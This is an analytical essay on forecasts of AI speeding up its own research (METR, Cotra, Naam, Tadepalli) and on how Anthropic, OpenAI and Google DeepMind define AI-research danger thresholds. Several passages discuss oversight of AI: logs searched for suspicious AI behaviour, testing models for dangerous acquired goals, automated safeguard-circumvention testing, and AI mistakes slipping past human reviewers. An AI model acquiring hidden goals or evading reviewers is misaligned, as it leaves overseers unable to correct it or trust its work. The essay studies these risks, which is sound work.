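Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026. At the steady rate, AI would reach 99% in spring 2031 if it started at 50%, and in late summer 2032 if it started at 25%. In the full model, automation also speeds up progress, but computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and better algorithms get harder to find. METR's note gives two median dates for 99%, late 2032 in its summary and mid-2032 in its list of observations. This difference is unimportant compared with the uncertainty in *v*. At the steady rate, going from 50% to 99% takes 2.7 years if 1/*v* is 1.5 and 7.5 years if it is 4.2.

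In this model, AI never becomes able to do every task. A takeoff measured from that point therefore never starts, and a takeoff by Davidson's measure never ends if "all tasks" means exactly 100%. Yet in most of Kwa's simulations, research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. Anyone waiting for AI that can do everything would see no takeoff during that increase.

Most of that increase, though, comes from growth in computing power rather than from AI doing the research. Kwa's assumptions make computing power about 1,000 times as large by 2035. With exponents near the middle of his ranges, 0.22 for labour and 0.68 for computing power, this alone raises output about 110 times. Hiring raises it by a factor of slightly less than two. Raising the automated share from 40% to 99.9% multiplies labour by 600 but output by only about four. The product is roughly 800, within his range. The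 model is therefore good evidence that research output could grow enormously without full automation, if its assumptions about chips hold, but partial automation accounts for only a modest share of that growth.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That is a strong claim to base on a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up. Many of its parameters are guesses he took from related models, so its agreement with them is weaker support than it looks. He also didn't design the model to forecast takeoff after AI surpasses human researchers. It doesn't represent research taste separately, and he says that superhuman taste could make takeoff faster than it predicts.

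### A bet on threefold acceleration

Forecasters can ask about the pace of progress instead of human-level AI. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2025 pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI or AI forecasting. They asked participants for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. At that pace, AI would make a year's worth of the earlier progress every four months.

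The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought the supply of computing power was unlikely to accelerate sharply and considered improvements made after the main training run the most likely source.

The survey also asked how the answers would change if AI passed various tests. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the two groups nearly agreed. The forecasts changed little if AI beat people at research tasks lasting a day, because many participants already expected this by 2027. The experts surveyed thought threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

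Oddly, the month-long projects raised the experts' median by only half a point. The experts may already have expected AI to succeed at such projects in most of the cases where progress triples, or a group of eight may be too small for its median to mean much. Only five of the eight had a relevant degree or research experience in machine learning. METR treats the results as suggestive, and it found signs that participants had understood the concepts differently.

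The question is a good model for later surveys because it specifies both a pace and a period for comparison. It measures observed acceleration, so a large increase in chips could satisfy it without any help from AI. It is also harder to satisfy than it sounds, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the end of 2026. If the whole field were then moving at twice its 2018–2024 pace, it would have to reach about four times that pace by the end of 2028 to average three times that pace over the two years. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic uses a later baseline and covers only one company, so it cannot settle the question, but it makes 8% look low.

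The two groups disagreed far more about consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including world energy use halving or doubling in a year. Superforecasters gave each event a probability below 0.5%, and the experts gave each more than 18%. The gap remained even under the assumption of a threefold or tenfold acceleration. People can evidently agree on how fast AI will improve without agreeing on what the improvement will do, so a government cannot use a forecast of takeoff speed to decide which group to believe.

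### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. This is about what METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup implies if the pace has exactly doubled. They also estimate that the real world was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

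They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by thezvi, quotes Lifland saying his median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
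| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research taste, continued at the same rate | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels, continued | Late 2027 |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up, continued | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Their data comes mostly from one company and the same few months. Some also depend on the staff surveys and on Anthropic's ratings of its own automation, both of which could be badly wrong.

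The February date is the least convincing. Three months earlier, an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance even in the fastest version of the model. Keeping only the simulations that match that speed-up therefore selects the most extreme ones, where automation takes off fastest, even if the 1.7 is too high or something outside the model caused part of the acceleration. Requiring the simulations to also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the forecast slower, so one extra data point matters a good deal. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of what went wrong with the model highly preliminary.

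The definition of a superhuman AI researcher has also changed. In April 2025, the AI had to match the best human researcher at every part of the job, work 30 times as fast and run in 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers. As of November 2026, the definition is roughly that a company would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. AI can pass this removal test while people still add a lot. The newer standard is probably easier to meet, which would explain a small part of the earlier date.

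thezvi agrees that forecasts should have moved in this direction but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, even among people who worry about AI takeover, most still expect the extreme risks a few years from now, not a few months.

### Whether partial automation feeds on itself

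The shortest forecasts depend on partial automation improving AI, which then automates more research and brings the next improvement sooner. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that if the acceleration compounds this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra published the post on 6 November, the day after METR's assessment. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

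She begins with the labour needed to double the pace of AI progress. Better algorithms account for only part of that progress, so they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour must be multiplied by the square of this figure, which is between 4 and 9.

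Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. A company that wants to keep up the new pace therefore needs its labour to grow faster than before. Since it cannot hire people much faster, the extra labour has to come from AI. Cotra guesses that the labour multiplier is now about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, though the agreement depends on her choice of exponents.

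Her extrapolation holds only if the pace keeps rising from there. How fast it rises depends on how much progress each further doubling requires. The table shows this with a simple calculation, where an "old year" is the progress Anthropic used to make in a year. METR estimates that Anthropic made about two old years of progress while its pace doubled, so each row begins with two.

| Progress needed for each doubling of the pace | Time for the next three doublings |
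|---|---|
| 2 old years every time | 9, 4 and 2 months |
| Twice as much each time (2, 4, 8) | 9, 9 and 9 months |
| Four times as much each time (2, 8, 32) | 9, 17 and 35 months |

If every doubling takes the same amount of progress, the pace would become infinite in less than a year and a half. Some limit would have to prevent that, but AI might be far beyond people by the time it did. If each doubling takes four times as much progress as the last, the acceleration fades. Cotra's extrapolation depends on something like the top row.

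METR's published figure does not distinguish between these cases because it is one average rate for the whole period since October 2025. It would be the same if Anthropic's pace had jumped once and then stayed constant. METR's view that AI's contribution grew during the year supports Cotra, but its reasons for that view are redacted.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the feedback loop is too weak for an imminent intelligence explosion. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, summarises the case he made there in September. He argued that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and that accelerating progress would take exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating, but METR's assessment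 has since weakened that point.

In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in real work. At OpenAI, the length of research task that AI completes four times out of five grew much more slowly between June and October than in AI 2027's forecast or on METR's trend, and the gap was widening. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He used little data from Anthropic because it had not released similarly detailed figures.

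Naam assumes that the length of task AI can finish reliably is the main limit on its effect on research. This is reasonable for a laboratory that hands whole projects to AI. It is less convincing where AI mostly assists people, as METR found it does at Anthropic, because an agent that needs correcting every hour can still help a researcher a lot. However, OpenAI's capability index has grown modestly even though OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, which supports Naam.

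Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work the Noahpinion post also describes, reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last, and their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This does not by itself rule out an explosion, since AI labour might grow faster than the difficulty. Their conclusion therefore assumes that AI won't add labour much faster than past spending did, and records from when people did nearly all the research are a poor guide to whether it will.

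The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went in about three years from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems. He argues that both fields have many easy results that an enormously persistent AI could collect. But a mathematician can check a proof without waiting weeks for a training run, so repeated attempts take much less time in mathematics than in AI research.

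Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's evidence but not the forecasts that others have built on it. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings. His main new point is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used to test ideas, which he expects companies to expand as AI makes researchers more productive. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the usual growth in experimental computing power would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI.

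Tadepalli expects this cause to be about as important as AI labour. Going by his own number, it seems somewhat less important if the 1.9 is correct, because 1.9/1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.5 for AI and everything else. But if the true acceleration is 1.4, the figure METR gets when it includes all developers, only about 1.13 is left, which would be a weak basis for predicting an explosion.

Tadepalli also finds the staff's estimates implausible. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, to losing its best models. OpenAI's researchers would give up only 40% of their headcount or 30% of their computing power to keep the newest AI, which by the same method implies a speed-up of about 1.3. But they would still have had GPT-5.2 without the newest AI, so that figure leaves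 out any help the older model already gave. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger than 1.3.

He also objects to the choice of endpoint. Even if AI surpasses people at AI research in 2027, it may still lack data and practice in other fields, and METR's evidence covers only AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman researcher to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything as more of the same kind of progress. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually doubt this step, so they could accept every figure in METR's assessment without changing their forecasts.

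More of METR's evidence from Anthropic might narrow the dispute over AI research by helping outsiders judge whether the acceleration was nearer 1.4 or 1.9 and whether it was still growing in October. Mother Jones reports that Cotra, whose extrapolation is among the most alarming, told readers that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

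## How company safety rules define the danger point

Leading AI companies publish safety policies with thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and several also have a threshold for AI research. Forecasters can wait for better evidence about how much AI speeds up research, but a company that has promised to take precautions at a threshold has to decide whether it has reached it. That decision may depend on how the company worded its promise.

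One reason for defining a danger point is speed. OpenAI warned in its 2023 safety framework, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, that AI that improves itself could produce a burst of gains that "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". A second reason is that people may lose track of what their AI is doing. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. Participants agreed that people would probably oversee research less closely as AI did more of it, partly because competition between companies would leave little time for checking.

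### Replacing researchers or speeding up progress

A company can define its threshold as the point when AI could do its researchers' work (a replacement test) or when AI has sped up AI progress by a stated amount (an acceleration test).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, includes both tests, and meeting either is enough. The replacement test requires models that could "fully substitute" for all the company's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The acceleration test has three conditions:

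- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined the same two ideas in their frameworks of 2025.

| Policy | Replacement test | Acceleration test |
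|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (higher of two levels) | A research agent better than human scientists | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

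The replacement tests require AI to do every task in AI research. The acceleration tests vary widely in how much speedup they require. A company that doubled its pace of research would meet Anthropic's test but fall far short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's test uses the word "substantially", which leaves the decision to someone's judgement.

OpenAI's lower level fits neither column because it measures added labour. It applied when a model helped every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Of the 28 researchers OpenAI surveyed in 2026, 27 preferred its latest model to such an engineer, which suggests that OpenAI had passed the lower level by then.

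### From a junior researcher to the pace of the whole company

Anthropic's replacement test used to be much easier to meet. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). AI would reach the lower level when it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher level when it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", roughly the growth of effective compute.

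In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident of this and that the decision took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The July 2026 version no longer mentions entry-level work and requires that AI be able to replace the entire research staff. Anthropic therefore dropped the earlier of its two warnings soon after it became hard to apply. It concedes in the July version that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties.

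The acceleration test changed too. In February, Anthropic described it as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could also mean doubling the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress itself. The difference is large, because doubling researchers' productivity with the same chips speeds up research by much less than a factor of two.

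In Anthropic's example of a true doubling of the pace of progress, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of progress in one would multiply effective compute by 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement in one. AI that helps only with algorithms must therefore triple the pace of that work to double the pace of progress overall.

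The next table shows how much labour this would take under the power formula. The last column assumes people never wait for AI, so the labour multiplier is 1/(1 − *f*).

| Exponent on labour, *a* | Labour multiplier needed | Automated share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | about 9,500 | 99.99% |
| 0.25 | 81 | 98.8% |
| 0.35 | 23 | 96% |
| 0.55 | 7.4 | 86% |

If chips matter most and the exponent *a* is 0.25 or lower, AI doubles the pace only when it does nearly all the research, so Anthropic's two tests would probably be met at about the same time. If *a* is 0.55, the acceleration test can be met while people still do a seventh of the work. How much extra warning the acceleration test provides depends on the same unknown exponent as the takeoff forecasts.

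### The step that METR found missing

A company that considers only whether AI can replace researchers can miss the danger from AI that speeds up their work. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. As METR objected in its May review, this left out the possibility that AI could contribute to the same danger by speeding up research without fully automating it.

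The criticism implies that the Risk Report's argument was roughly that automated research is dangerous because it could make AI improve too fast for anyone to control, and that Opus 4.6 does not pose this danger because it cannot automate research. This conclusion would follow only if nothing short of full automation could make progress much faster. But in the last row of the table, a model that does 86% of the research, and so does not fully automate it, makes algorithms improve three times as fast as usual. Anthropic's policy, which it rewrote in the same month, already treated a doubled pace as a separate threshold, so the Risk Report's argument covered less than the policy did.

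METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests since the release of Opus 4.6 had indicated that the model could not do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. The lack of public reports is better evidence against full automation than against acceleration, since a company could speed up its research considerably without outsiders hearing about it.

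### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

Anthropic applied the acceleration test several times in the second half of 2026, and its conclusion changed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering. The table also includes Anthropic's statements about particular models.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
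|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report | Acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling attributable to AI |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
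| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The early statements were closer to the threshold of 2 than they sound. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated in the September system card that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the August report. The uncertainty is several tenths, too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so any exact date for crossing the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

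On 6 November, between the two amendments, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She based this on METR's finding that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

Whether she was right depends on the baseline. Anthropic's rule requires progress to be twice as fast as each of two baselines. The first is the fastest rate the company sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Comparing progress with this rate gives an observed acceleration. The second is the rate the company would expect now without much help from AI, and this comparison gives something close to a progress multiplier. Cotra's two-point summary of the rule includes only the first. If METR's central estimate of 1.9 is correct and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the first comparison gives 1.9 and the second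 only about 1.6. Neither is strictly a doubling, although the range of uncertainty includes one in both cases.

In the first comparison, a company that speeds up without much help from AI can raise its own baseline, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic is fairly confident that factors other than AI caused its speed-up in 2025, though it thinks AI has been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. If progress without much help from AI had been 1.3 times as fast for three generations of models, that rate would become the new baseline, and Anthropic would need double that, or 2.6 times the original pace, to meet the test.

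Anthropic avoided most of these difficulties by relying on the word "expect". The rule counts a doubling the company foresees as well as one it has measured, and the determination of 10 November is based on future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This also explains how Anthropic could deny, one day earlier, that Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, because the system card covers a single model while the prospectus describes where the company's research is heading.

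There is a good case for counting expectations because, as Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus, much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a faster trend appears in test scores, the company has already done the research that caused it and may be well into the next round. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. As Zinner notes, Anthropic did not name the models it had in mind or give a date or an expected amount of acceleration, and its forecasts for future models were among the material it removed from METR's assessment.

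Anthropic seems to have made the announcement quietly. Two days later, Zinner found nothing about it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors could read it in an amendment to the prospectus. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the same amendment set a price of $70 to $78 a share. At the top of that range, the company would be worth about $1.02 trillion. A company that sells shares has strong legal reasons to disclose its risks, but some buyers may see AI that speeds up its own development as a reason to pay more, so it is hard to tell from the choice of document whether Anthropic was being cautious or optimistic.

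### What Anthropic now has to do

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless the company could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor's *anthropic eases ai safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic replaced this requirement with more flexible responses. One executive argued that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

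Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its plans for the threshold include ambitious research projects on security and what it calls "eyes on everything", which means keeping logs of all critical work on AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to test its models systematically for dangerous goals they may have acquired. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October it completed another planned item, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The system is meant to perform at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to do the same work.

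The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by a leading state could not steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe. It should also have controls that would stop its own chief executive from misusing the models. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unless others do.

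Two firmer duties depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold for AI research. If a Risk Report covers such a model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions, Anthropic must give a nearly complete version to at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company and ask for public comments within 30 days. On a literal reading, the determination of 10 November does not yet trigger this duty, because it concerns expected models, and Anthropic judges that its newest released model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic can still arrange a review voluntarily, as it did with METR.

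The other duty also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it could already apply. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. That evidence will be hard to get, because companies keep their best models secret for months. Anthropic would have the least reason to believe it was safely ahead when several companies were speeding up together.

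The threshold therefore leads to more monitoring and reporting but rarely to a pause, so its exact wording matters less in practice than it did under the old policy. The milder consequences may also have made it easier for Anthropic to declare the threshold met. That would be an advantage of the new policy, because a company that has to stop work when it meets a threshold has a strong incentive to conclude that it hasn't.

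### Choosing between a late test and a private one

Anthropic's statements of 9 and 10 November are the best evidence so far of how the two tests differ in use. The company considers the acceleration test met, but it judged in the system card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to replace its research staff. If its policy had contained only a replacement test, it would not have declared any test met.

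Replacement tests have practical advantages. A company can try them on a particular model before releasing it, and it doesn't have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Toner and colleagues sort the necessary skills into four levels: engineering, experiments, research ideas, and strategy and leadership. When they published their report in January 2026, several benchmarks existed for the first level and a few for the second, but they knew of none for the top two. A realistic test of those would need a company's secret code, data and records of past experiments. Tests based on public projects might turn up in a model's training data.

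AI can replace a whole research staff only after it reaches the top of the ladder, so the decisive evidence may appear only shortly before it does. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to get from each rung to the next. This might give some warning, but it would work badly if the last skill proved much harder than the others or if one advance brought several skills at once.

An acceleration test comes closer to measuring what people fear, and it works even if AI's skills develop unevenly, but good evidence for it is hard to get. Toner and colleagues point out that benchmarks can give early warning but don't reflect real working conditions, while information from inside companies reflects real use but arrives late. Outsiders get this inside information only when companies volunteer it, and companies may select what supports the story they want to tell investors. At Anthropic,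 for example, METR needed 11 weeks of access to estimate the acceleration, and it could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

More data would not settle every disagreement, because workshop participants who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could both explain away evidence against them. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau saw a limit to the models' intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress blamed poor software that somebody would soon improve. When AI took over more research tasks, those expecting rapid progress thought this would speed up the rest, while those expecting a plateau thought these were just the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard either to detect or to rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

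This is a particular problem for the third condition in Anthropic's rule, that continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Good data could show fairly well whether progress has doubled, but less well how much of the doubling is due to AI. The experts disagreed about whether the acceleration will continue, and each side could see the same data and keep its old opinion.

The acceleration test also misses one of the two dangers. Suppose research gets harder and AI does just enough extra work to keep progress at its old pace. The company would never observe a doubling, but it could come to depend on research that nobody on its staff fully understands. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. They propose measuring it separately, for example by checking how often AI's mistakes get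 past human reviewers and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. Neither of Anthropic's tests measures this gap, though the company's plan to log and search all critical development work addresses the same concern.

A policy could combine the tests with earlier, milder triggers. It could require some of the precautions when progress reaches 1.5 times its earlier rate. By the estimate that thezvi reports, Anthropic would have met that condition by September, about seven weeks before it declared the full threshold met. The policy could also restore the level for entry-level research, which a company can test model by model, although the judgement would be partly subjective.

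Someone outside the company would still have to see the data. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share the most sensitive measures only with auditors or governments. Toner and colleagues describe a similar split between detailed reports for the government and general ones for the public. Some workshop participants with government experience spoke well of AI companies' willingness to share information informally, but Toner and colleagues caution that strict legal requirements could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what to disclose.
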